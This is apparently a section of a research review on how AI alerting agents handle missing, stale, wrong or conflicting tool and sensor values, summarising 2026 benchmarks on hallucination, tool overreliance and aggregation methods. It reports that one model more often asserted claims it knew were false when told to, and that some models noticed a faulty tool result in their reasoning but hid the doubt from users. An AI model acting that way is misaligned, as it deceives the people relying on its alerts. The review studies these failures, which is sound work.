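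Newer systems do better. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) reports results from August 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.8, with added software checks, passed 90% of single runs on hallucination tasks. It passed all three attempts on 7 of the 10 tasks, but ten tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from the model.

An alerting agent gets its request from the operator's instructions and its output form, and it can't leave a required field blank even when it lacks the information. Instructions can also lead the agent directly to a false statement. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to go along with system-prompt instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged them to be low-harm.

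### Hallucination and abstention rates in 2026

Published rates differ enormously because they have different denominators. The SimpleQA runs by Kalai and colleagues (2026), from February 2026, allow a direct comparison of wrong answers and abstentions. Their scores with and without a one-point penalty imply these approximate rates when the models received no instructions about scoring:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
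|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The last column matters most for an agent with a gap in its data. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers, but when it did not answer correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 gave fewer correct answers and abstained about half the time.

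Later models are more accurate but don't consistently abstain more. Without search or other tools, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, leaving 27% wrong, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for its non-hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*. However, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination, so some progress has gone beyond knowledge.

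Rates on everyday requests are far lower. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader with web access. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to Aigazine. The model probably knows or can find the answers to most such prompts, so these figures are weak evidence of what it would do when a query returns nothing.

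## When a tool returns a wrong or stale value

An agent can also make a false statement when its tools return every value it needs. Suppose the ventilation query returns "running", but the value comes from a cache that last updated this morning, and the fan has since stopped. The message "Ventilation is running normally" is grounded but false, so comparing it with the context would not reveal the error.

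A tool can fail loudly, by returning a visible error such as a timeout, or quietly, by returning a well-formed value that is wrong. A stale value, which was right when the tool recorded it, is one kind of quiet failure. An agent can catch a quiet failure only by comparing the value with something else, such as a fact from its training, a calculation it can do itself or another reading.

### Noticing a failure

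Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice loud and quiet tool faults. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. A program between the agent and its tools injected at most one fault per trial. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet fault altered a result but kept its format, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

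A separate language model then read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched a human's on 86% of 92 trials. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
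|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 91.3% |

The three loud faults had almost identical rates, although each calls for a different response. This suggests that agents react to the error message itself. If agents would have reported some problem in 26.8% of the quiet-failure trials anyway, as in the first row, the wrong value drew a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining trials.

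Missing a quiet failure seemed to have little effect on the final state of the environment, which matched that of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% between two fault-free runs. This measure covers only what the agent changed, such as files it moved or orders it placed. A wrong value that the agent only reads still affects what it reports, and reports are all that an alerting agent produces.

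Each of the three model families included a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before acting, and a non-reasoning model. The reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds recovered from faults about equally well. The difference in noticing was clear only for Qwen, at 16.6 points, so it may not apply to reasoning models in general. The judge also had only the agents' written output, so it counted a problem as missed if an agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

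Kraishan also tried an obvious remedy on one pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning. A line added to the system prompt told the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. The rate at which the agent noticed failures rose by 2.5 points with reasoning and 0.6 points without, both within the range of chance. For quiet failures, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

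### Adoption and override rates

An agent may fail to notice a wrong value and still not use it, so Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured whether false content reached the final answer. Their adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool output in which the agent's answer contains the false content. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. A high override rate shows that false content is displacing correct answers, whereas a high adoption rate may only show that the model had no better information.

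The researchers tested 14 models with three tools and changed only the part of each result that bore on the answer. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to support a false answer that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. An agent looking up the German chancellor, for example, would read that Olaf Scholz was chancellor, although he had left office. The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that summarises documents for the main one. In its summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, convolution might replace attention as the basis of the design. The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor of up to two, and reversed the sign for half the problems.

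| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages over the 14 models, and individual models varied widely. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the wrong calculations but 67.7% of the wrong search answers, so a model that resists errors from one tool may still accept them from another.

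Agents adopted obvious errors less often. They adopted 56.3% of wrong calculations that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. When the search results gave the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, average adoption fell to 12.6%. An agent in the boiler room would probably question a reading of −4 ppm, but a reading of 4 ppm from a stuck sensor looks the same as one from a working sensor in clean air.

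The search figures partly reflect a reasonable policy of trusting fresh results over memory, since an agent that did the opposite would often be wrong about who holds an office today. The researchers also removed the correct answer from the results, so further searching could not recover it. Models adopted the altered answer more often for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%), but the override rate was over 50% in both groups. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

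Arithmetic is a fairer test of judgement because the model can redo the sum. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the problems unaided, but adopted the tool's wrong result on 49 to 60% of the problems they could solve. The prompt included an instruction to use the tool, which may have made them less likely to work out the answer themselves. When the researchers put the same wrong number in the user's message without providing a tool, the average adoption rate across six models fell from 40.2% to 1.8%.

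More capable models did better at search but still often failed. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption rates ranged from 49% to 59% and override rates from 33% to 40%. The override rates are imprecise because there were so few questions. Sonnet 5's 33%, for example, is compatible with a true rate between 14% and 55%.

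Errors also combine when an agent uses several tools. On 54 problems that required an agent to look up a fact and then calculate with it, six models averaged over 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned false content, accuracy fell to 26% with a sub-agent and 20% with web search.

### Right in the reasoning, wrong in the reply

An agent may adopt a wrong value even when its reasoning identifies the problem. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning in 355 runs where Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a false calculation. It mentioned a conflict or a fault in the tool's result in 88% of the runs and contained the correct value in 73%, but none of the replies warned the user. A larger Qwen model mentioned a conflict in 96% of such runs and warned the user in 7%.

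Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. Most of the answers with warnings came from Muse, and without it the figure was 1.5%. The two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often than Qwen, in 4 to 15% of the runs with readable reasoning, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, so the difference may reflect what the summaries leave out.

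A person who sees only the alert would therefore not learn that the agent had doubts. This also makes Kraishan's result harder to interpret, because some agents that seemed to miss a quiet failure may have noticed it without saying so.

### Prompts, labels, training and steering

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce adoption. One prompt told the model to compare each result with its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. Another told it to run a different check if the two conflicted, and a third to tell the user about any conflict. Without any of these instructions, the six models in this test adopted false content in 75.4% of runs with web search, 39.0% with the sub-agent and 40.2% with the code executor. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added or removed, on average:

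| Measure | Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption when the tool was wrong | Compare | −7.8 | −9.7 | −9.0 |
| | Verify | −5.4 | −3.8 | −9.8 |
| | Disclose | −3.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Accuracy when the tool was right | Compare | −3.3 | −4.4 | +0.2 |
| | Verify | 0.0 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| | Disclose | −0.9 | −1.7 | +0.1 |

The gains are small. In web search, the first instruction reduced adoption of wrong results by 7.8 points, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were right. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if at least about 30% of search results were false. The verification prompt is a better choice because it preserved accuracy. It helped with calculations, where Kraishan's request for a brief check changed nothing, perhaps because the verification prompt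 named a specific action.

Reliability labels had a weaker effect. When the researchers labeled search results as low reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. Without that instruction, the labels made no significant difference.

Training did not reliably help either. The most consistent method, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of responses to train models to favour the one that resisted the false result. It reduced adoption of false results in all three models, but by less than 5 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful resistance raised adoption from 69% to 79% and lowered accuracy when the tool returned correct results from 94.5% to 85.6%.

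A simple classifier, reading the models' internal activity just after a calculation came back, separated false results from correct ones almost perfectly, even in runs where the model went on to accept the false result. The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activity as the model generates its answer. A small amount of steering reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when results were false from 23% to 29%. At the strongest setting, its accuracy when results were correct fell from 100% to 10%. The other two models gained little accuracy at any positive setting.

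### When following the tool is the right choice

An adoption rate describes behaviour after a tool has failed, and a model can score well by ignoring its tools altogether. Suppose an agent follows the tool in 90% of conflicts, whichever source is right, and one of the two always is. If the tool is right in 95% of the conflicts, the agent's accuracy on them is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%.

If the tool is right in only 20%, it is

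0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 26%.

The follow rate is the same in both cases, so it says little about judgement unless one also knows which source was right.

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, built a test that controls for this. They asked small open models 542 factual questions without a tool, requiring a best guess, and then asked again with a tool result that they had made either correct or incorrect. This gives four cases, shown here with the results for the four models trained to follow instructions:

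| Model's own answer | Tool's value | Best response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer | No conflict to resolve |
| Right | Wrong | Keep its own answer | Kept it in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool | Followed it in 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Point out the conflict and abstain | Repeated the tool's value in 78.4–86.0% |

The four models used correct tool results well, but mostly because they used nearly all results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the best at keeping a right answer when the tool was wrong, and it still gave up that answer in 83% of cases. Two annotators read 120 responses that had followed an incorrect tool and found none that acknowledged the disagreement between the tool and the model's own answer.

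Attempts to make the models more sceptical of their tools often made them worse at something else. When instructed to judge which source was more likely to be right, Llama kept 32 points more of its own correct answers but followed correct tools 9 points less often. It also became 54 points less likely to abstain after the tool returned an explicit error. Fine-tuning Gemma on correct choices improved its resistance to wrong results by 17.0 points and its use of correct ones by 5.6, but the same method made Mistral more likely to reject tool results, whether right or wrong. Of the 20 combinations of method and model, 19 reduced abstention after errors or on unanswerable questions. A method that helps an alerting agent resist wrong values could therefore make it more dangerous when a tool reports an error, because the agent may be less likely to abstain.

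Ignoring a correct source can be a larger problem than trusting a wrong one. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven recent models numerical summaries of a simulated chemical plant and asked them to identify the fault, if any. The models were right 64.7% of the time on their own and 77.4% of the time when the context included a conventional statistical classifier's prediction, but the classifier alone scored 83.3%. The models rejected the classifier's label in 140 of the 295 cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in 15 of the 99 cases where they had been right and the classifier was wrong.

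Claude Opus 5.5 never gave up a correct diagnosis in that test, so it would have had a perfect override rate, but it also never accepted a correction. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the corrections but kept only 25% of its correct diagnoses when the classifier was wrong. An instruction to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either reduced wrongly abandoned diagnoses from 15 to 6 but increased missed corrections from 140 to 161. The models may have discounted the classifier's label because the prompts described it as prior information, not physical evidence.

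### Whether stronger models defer more

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) found that more capable models can defer more to a tool. Their agents sorted research papers into 40 subject classes with the help of a graph neural network, which makes predictions from the citations linking the papers. The agents' final answers matched the network's prediction 60% of the time with a Qwen2.5 language model of 1.5 billion parameters, and 97 to 98% of the time with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion.

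This made the agents less accurate than they could have been. Among papers whose citation links mostly stayed within one subject, the network was right 71% of the time, while an agent with the 7-billion-parameter model and a tool for looking up the subjects of linked papers was right 81%. The agents also had access to a score that indicated when the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of queries the largest model made a single tool call and never consulted the score.

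Yang and colleagues found that larger models usually adopted fewer false results. Qwen3's adoption rate fell from 81.9% to 75.7% in search and from 52.2% to 37.9% in arithmetic when model size increased from 30 to 235 billion parameters. Gemma's rate also fell in search and with the sub-agent. The exception was GPT-OSS in arithmetic, where the larger model adopted 58.0% of false results and the smaller one 54.6%. Varlamov and colleagues got mixed results from a single test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It kept 21% of its right answers, more than any of the smaller models, but abstained after only 44% of explicit tool errors, while the smaller models abstained after 74 to 99%.

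These findings conflict less than they appear to. The smallest model that Wang and Vemuri tested at full scale disagreed with the network partly because it was not very capable, and departing from the network's output made it less accurate. Nearly all of the rise in agreement came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the rise does not establish a trend for the much larger models now in use. Mistral and OLMo models of about 7 billion parameters matched the network only 53% and 60% of the time. Following the network was also usually sensible, because in every group of papers the network was more accurate than the largest agent without any tool.

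Larger models know more facts and make fewer arithmetic errors, so they are better equipped to catch a false result. That advantage may disappear when the tool supplies something the model could not know. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false calculations than the non-reasoning version (39.4% against 52.2%), but a model cannot work out the carbon monoxide level in a room by reasoning for longer.

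### What remains untested for live sensors

The override rate has no direct equivalent for live measurements. A model cannot determine the gas level in a boiler room without a sensor, so it has no correct answer of its own for a false reading to override. An agent can still check whether a reading is physically possible and whether it fits recent readings, but neither check would detect a sensor stuck at a normal value.

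Querying the sensor again helps only if the second result is more accurate. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested agents that analysed small data tables through tools that sometimes returned altered results. When only the first result was false, running the whole task a second time raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89% to 100%. In a more controlled test, all 48 retries succeeded when the new evidence was clean and none did when it was still corrupted. The faults in Kraishan's study also occurred only once per trial, whereas a sensor that has drifted will return much the same wrong value every time.

 

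That 2026 audit of a collection of scientific tools found that silent failures can arise anywhere in the chain between agent and tool, so faulty software can deliver a wrong value even when the sensor works.

Stale values need their own tests. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) treats each tool result in the context as a cached copy that may no longer match its source. Its system can refresh the copy but does not revise plans or decisions the agent has already based on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) explains that whether a copy is still reliable depends on how much time has passed and how fast the quantity changes. For example, a gas reading may be out of date after ten minutes, while a boiler's model number would still be good. The agent can judge this only if each result includes the time of measurement, and stored notes from earlier sessions make it harder to judge.

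The few experiments with sensor-like data had conflicting results. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three commercial models explained the actions of a simulated power-grid controller whose demand readings were off by 600 megawatts, about 0.9% of capacity. None flagged a problem. The error may have been too small to notice, and the paper acknowledges that the result means little unless a basic statistical detector would have caught it. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which correct numerical readings barely affected the models' decisions, which followed users' statements instead. The fact that models often accept false search results therefore does not show that an agent will rely too heavily on a gas sensor.

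The published adoption rates also do not measure how often sensors fail. If a sensor returned a wrong value once in 1,000 queries and the agent adopted 68% of those wrong values, about one message in 1,500 would contain the error. The harm would depend on whether the error caused a false alarm or a missed alert, which adoption rates do not distinguish.

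## When sensors or detectors contradict each other

A stuck sensor can go unnoticed until a second sensor disagrees with it. In the boiler room, sensor A reads 180 ppm and sensor B reads 4 ppm, which suggests that one of them may be faulty. The readings alone do not show which one, and the agent still has to choose a level and write a message.

A likelihood ratio expresses how much each reading should count. It is the probability of the reading if there is a leak, divided by its probability if there is none. With each sensor's 98% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate, the ratios are

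A high: 0.98 / 0.01 = 98

B low: 0.02 / 0.99 ≈ 0.020

If the sensors sample the same air and err independently, the ratios multiply to about 2 and raise the odds of a leak from 1:999 to about 2:999. This is the 0.2% probability given earlier, still above the 0.1% alert threshold.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that B is stuck at a low value. Then

P(B low | leak) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118

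P(B low | no leak) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.991

B's ratio rises to about 0.12 and the probability of a leak to 1.2%. The low reading is less reassuring because a stuck sensor would give it in either case. Doubts about A have the opposite effect:

| Assumption | Ratio for A high | Ratio for B low | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors work | 98 | 0.020 | 0.2% |
| 10% chance that B is stuck low | 98 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
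| B is certainly stuck low | 98 | 1 | 8.9% |
| 10% chance that A is stuck high | 9 | 0.020 | 0.02% |
| 10% chance of each fault | 9 | 0.12 | 0.11% |

The fourth row falls below the threshold, so an agent that distrusts A could decide not to issue an alert. The stored note about A's false alarm last week is a poor reason for that decision, because even a working sensor gives a false alarm about every four days. The site's rule also requires an alert at 50 ppm, whatever the agent thinks of the sensor. Both readings may be right if A is beside the boiler and B is by the door, in which case B's reading is weak evidence about the air near A.

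The context supports the message "The sensors disagree. Treat this as a possible leak." "There is a leak" is too strong, since it would be false about ten times in eleven even if B were certainly stuck. "All clear" would usually be true, but it does not account for a reading more than three times the limit, and it would give false reassurance whenever there was a leak.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, applies a similar standard to conflicting evidence. An agent passes if it tells the user that the sources disagree, and fails if it picks one without mentioning the conflict. An alert also needs to tell staff what to do, because they cannot do much with a report of disagreement alone.

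### Voting, weighting and Dawid–Skene estimation

The simplest rule for combining sources that disagree is majority voting. The Condorcet jury theorem, as stated in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), justifies this rule: if every source is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of sources grows. Three independent sources that are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority 97.2% of the time. If there are only two sensors and they disagree, the vote is tied. Voting also gives good and poor sources equal weight and ignores the different consequences of a miss and a false alarm.

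Reliability weighting gives more accurate sources more influence. For independent sources with known accuracy p, the best weight in a two-way choice is log(p / (1 − p)). A source with 99% accuracy gets a weight of 4.6 and one with 90% accuracy gets 2.2, so one 99% source narrowly outweighs two 90% sources. The likelihood ratios in the boiler room example apply the same idea but treat misses and false alarms separately. Weighting fails when a source's accuracy has changed since it was measured. For example, a sensor that did well in last year's calibration keeps its high weight after its reading gets stuck.

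Dawid–Skene estimation, a method from 1979, estimates each source's error rates without known answers. It starts with a guess for each case, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each source departs from those guesses. It then uses these error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This can expose one bad source among several good ones. But if half or more of the sources are wrong in the same way, their agreement looks like accuracy, and the method may assign high error rates to the accurate sources instead.

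A shared fault undermines all three rules. Suppose a third sensor in the boiler room, C, also reads low, and B and C each have a 10% chance of being stuck low. If they stick independently, C's reading cuts the probability of a leak from 1.2% to 0.14%. If they share a power supply and always stick together, it cuts the probability only to 1.0%. A majority vote would be two to one for "no leak" in both cases.

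If all sources' errors have the same correlation ρ, then by a standard formula n sources are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.44, nine sources are equivalent to two, and adding more can never raise that above 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about this much redundancy among nine language models used as graders. Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote on one of the paper's four datasets, apparently because the graders' errors were so correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) tries to correct such over-counted agreement by modelling the dependence directly, but this requires enough data to estimate which sources tend to fail together, which a site with three gas sensors and a few leaks a year would struggle to collect.

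### Four intrusion detectors, up to three of them corrupted

In October 2026, Zhang compared these rules with language models that judged network traffic from the outputs of four detectors. The traffic came from CIC-IDS2017, a laboratory dataset in which each record, called a flow, describes one connection between computers. Each flow is either benign or one of five kinds of attack. Two detectors were almost perfect on the test data, and a simple rule-based one was 99.3% accurate. The fourth could only label a flow as benign or anomalous, and was right 81% of the time.

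Zhang then corrupted zero to three detectors. The corrupted detectors all gave the same wrong answer, labelling an attack as benign or a benign flow as one particular attack. Their confidence scores were typical of their correct answers, so the models could not use them to spot the fault. The models received each detector's type, training data, output and confidence, and could choose a verdict or pass the case to a human analyst.

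The table gives results for runs in which the same detectors stayed corrupted throughout. The main figure is accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. The figure in brackets is the follow rate, the share of corrupted flows on which the verdict matched the false label.

| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71% (29%) | 31% (69%) | 0% (100%) |
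| Reliability-weighted vote | 100% | 98% (2%) | 53% (47%) | 7% (93%) |
| Dawid–Skene | 100% | 100% (0%) | 45% (55%) | 0% (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 72% (2%) | 29% (19%) | 7% (49%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning step by step | 100% | 69% (5%) | 32% (30%) | 13% (56%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 50% (0%) | 16% (7%) | 0% (39%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 99% | 88% (1%) | 35% (19%) | 2% (50%) |

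With one corrupted detector, both weighting and Dawid–Skene did much better than either model. With three, every method failed, which is unavoidable when the only evidence is the detectors' outputs and most of them give the same false answer. The models' one advantage was abstaining more often where the statistical rules gave a wrong verdict. An abstention counts as an error here, but an analyst may still catch the attack after one, whereas a false "benign" closes the case.

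With two corrupted detectors, Dawid–Skene reached 84% when the fault moved between detectors from flow to flow and 45% when the same two stayed corrupted. In the second case, it estimated that the corrupted detectors were almost perfectly reliable.

The models also had trouble when no detector was corrupted. On 300 flows where the detectors disagreed, reliability weighting and Dawid–Skene were at least 99% accurate, but Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 63%. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its accuracy from 37% to 23%. The detectors disagreed on only 0.67% of test flows, but Zhang estimates that at this rate a model would send analysts about 2,400 easily resolved flows a day.

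Zhang next varied the confidence that a single corrupted detector reported. The models adopted its label on at most 9% of flows at any confidence level, but they abstained more often when the reported confidence was higher. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of flows when the wrong detector reported 50% confidence and on 13% when it reported 99%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B abstained more than the 7B model at every level, on 29 to 48% of flows.

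The models' explanations suggest that they were mostly counting detectors. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of the explanations cited a conflict, even when three of the four detectors agreed. When they adopted a false label, 95% cited the number of detectors that supported it. A model's explanation may not show how it reached its verdict, but counting detectors would fit the results.

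### Checking the dispute against separate evidence

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification, adds a source that the detectors cannot influence. It works in four steps:

1. Each detector gets one equal vote, and the system ignores the reported confidence.
2. The system measures conflict as one minus the share of detectors that support the leading verdict.
3. It compares the flow's raw measurements with known examples of each kind of traffic. The score for a verdict is the distance to the nearest example of any other kind, divided by the distance to the nearest example of that kind. A score above 1 supports the verdict.
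4. If the conflict is above 0.25, or the comparison does not support the winning verdict, the system escalates the flow.

Either a fixed rule or a language model then settles the escalated flows. The rule picks the higher-scoring of the two leading candidates, or abstains if neither score is above 1. The model receives the same scores in words, along with the detectors' outputs and estimated accuracy.

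| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the check | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the check | 100% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| Comparison with known examples alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed rule never adopted a corrupted label. It equalled or beat the models except with three corrupted detectors, where it abstained more often. Even there, only Qwen had a statistically clear gain over the rule, of 8 points, and only when the fault moved between detectors. On clean traffic the system escalated fewer than 1% of flows, so it rarely called a model. It escalated 54% of flows with one corrupted detector and all of them with two or more.

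In the last row of the table, however, the comparison alone was right every time, so the detectors and the model could only make the result worse. The experiment shows that an accurate independent check can protect an agent from corrupted detectors. It is weaker evidence about checks that make mistakes, which Zhang tested separately.

An earlier version of the system gave the models more information and did worse. It weighted the detectors by estimated reliability, which sometimes removed the correct verdict from the candidates before the check could test it. In the 307 escalated flows where a model adopted the corrupted label, the score always favored the correct label, but 88% of the explanations cited the check as support for the corrupted one. A revised prompt stated the result as a plain category, such as "supports DoS", and made the model repeat it before giving a verdict. Accuracy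 rose to between 94% and 100%. Zhang treats the improvement as a hypothesis because failures on the test set had motivated the change.

### When the check is wrong

Zhang made the comparison unreliable by moving between 5% and 30% of the known examples into the wrong category, which reduced its accuracy when used alone to between 90% and 59%. With no more than one corrupted detector, the system's accuracy fell by almost as much, and the system even overruled four correct detectors. Adding the comparison as a fifth, weighted vote worked much better in these cases, with at least 98% accuracy, because the uncorrupted detectors could outvote its errors.

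The ranking reversed once two or more detectors were corrupted. With three corrupted, the models using the check were right on 81% of flows at the lowest noise level and 52% at the highest, compared with 27% and 7% for the fifth-vote method. The better design therefore depends on whether the detectors or the check is more likely to fail, so a site has to measure how often each one fails.

The fixed rule was also safer when the comparison was wrong. It abstained on 87 to 92% of those flows, while Qwen adopted the comparison's answer and was right on at most 4% of them.

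The faults in this study were artificial, and they did not adapt to the defence. The check also used the same kind of raw traffic measurements as three of the detectors, so an attacker who disguised the traffic could fool both. In the boiler room, an independent check would need a different type of sensor with its own power supply, because another sensor of the same model as B could easily share B's fault.

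### Physical sensors

Experiments on physical sensors usually test a sensor reading that conflicts with a statement in the text, or measurements of different quantities that point to different conclusions. These experiments rarely test two instruments that disagree about the same quantity.

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) tested how well ten open models that accept images and text could judge a car's speed from dashcam images. With a correct speed in the prompt, Qwen3-VL's score for sorting speeds into three classes rose from 41% to 82%. Performance fell sharply when the prompt contained a wrong speed, and the models often followed that number over the images. The errors did not come only from a failure to see motion, because speeds the researchers estimated from the models' internal activity were off by about 5 km/h on average, compared with 10 to 17 km/h for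 the speeds the models stated.

Wearable sensors had little influence on models' answers in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, which tested models on readings that contradicted a user's false claim, such as "I'm sitting" when the motion data indicated walking. The four open models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, chose the answer the sensor supported in at most 1.6% of cases when the readings were raw motion figures, in 8 to 38% when they were smart-home event logs, and in 5 to 55% when they were labelled health readings with a personal baseline.

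The paper attributes this to misplaced trust in users, but the models may have been unable to read the data. In checks without a user claim, they answered only 29–41% of the four-choice questions correctly, against 25% for guessing. An intervention that weakened the influence of the user's claim inside two of the models raised accuracy on the motion data to 22–28%, which is about the guessing rate. It also made the models worse at using sensor data when there was no conflict. A gas alarm reading such as "Sensor A: 180 ppm, limit 50 ppm" is much closer to the labelled health readings than to raw motion figures, so the near-zero results may not apply to it.

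### Conflicting signs in patients

In intensive care, a patient may look calm while a monitor shows dangerously low blood pressure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 such cases from hospital records for *CARE*. The patients reported no pain and were not agitated, but their mean arterial pressure had been below 65 mmHg for more than five minutes of the past hour. The models had to predict whether organ function would worsen significantly within 12 hours, which it did in half the cases.

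| Method | Worsening cases caught | Stable cases recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 83% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 38% | 60% | 49% |
| LLaDA2.1-Flash | 94% | 7% | 50% |
| Majority vote of all three | 43% | 56% | 49% |
| Best debate between the three | 28% | 74% | 51% |
| CARE, a staged process | 52% | 57% | 55% |

A coin toss would average 50%. LLaDA predicted decline for almost everyone and GPT-OSS for few, but none of the single models could tell the two groups apart. Voting and debate did not fix this. In CARE, GPT-5 designs a scale of patient states without seeing any patient's values, and a local model then gathers evidence and moves the patient along that scale. CARE's gain was small, and it disappeared when Qwen or LLaDA was the local model. The cases may also be hard for anyone to predict, since a calm appearance and low blood pressure can both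 be accurate.

A conflict can also stay hidden because the model receives data from only one of the sensors. In *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a heart rhythm derived from an optical pulse sensor, the type used in smartwatches. In 300 selected cases, the sensor indicated a regular rhythm while a simultaneous electrocardiogram, which the model was not given, showed an irregular one. The model accepted the false rhythm every time, which is unsurprising because nothing in its context contradicted the reading.

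When the researchers then gave the model an estimate of the pulse signal's reliability, made from that signal alone, it corrected 45% of its errors. It still corrected about 19% when the estimate came from another patient, so some of the improvement came from general caution rather than the evidence. The warning also led to unnecessary checks in about 4% of cases where the model had been right to use a reliable reading. At a site with one sensor, such an estimate may be the only available sign of a fault.

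### Keeping the decision within bounds

Some driving systems let a model help settle a conflict without giving it full control of the result. *VeriFuse* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines detections from a car and a roadside unit. When the two disagree about an object, a vision-language model may select one of the proposed positions, request a correction from a fixed list, or, if only the roadside unit reported the object, reject it. Ordinary code calculates the final position.

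As a result, the design guarantees that no model output can erase an object that the car's own detector found. The guarantee doesn't cover objects that both detectors missed. How well the model chooses within these limits has to be measured. In tests where the data arrived 300 milliseconds late, the car-side detection score fell by 1.7%. A similar limit in the boiler room would let the agent explain the conflict between A and B but not lower the level that A's reading had triggered.

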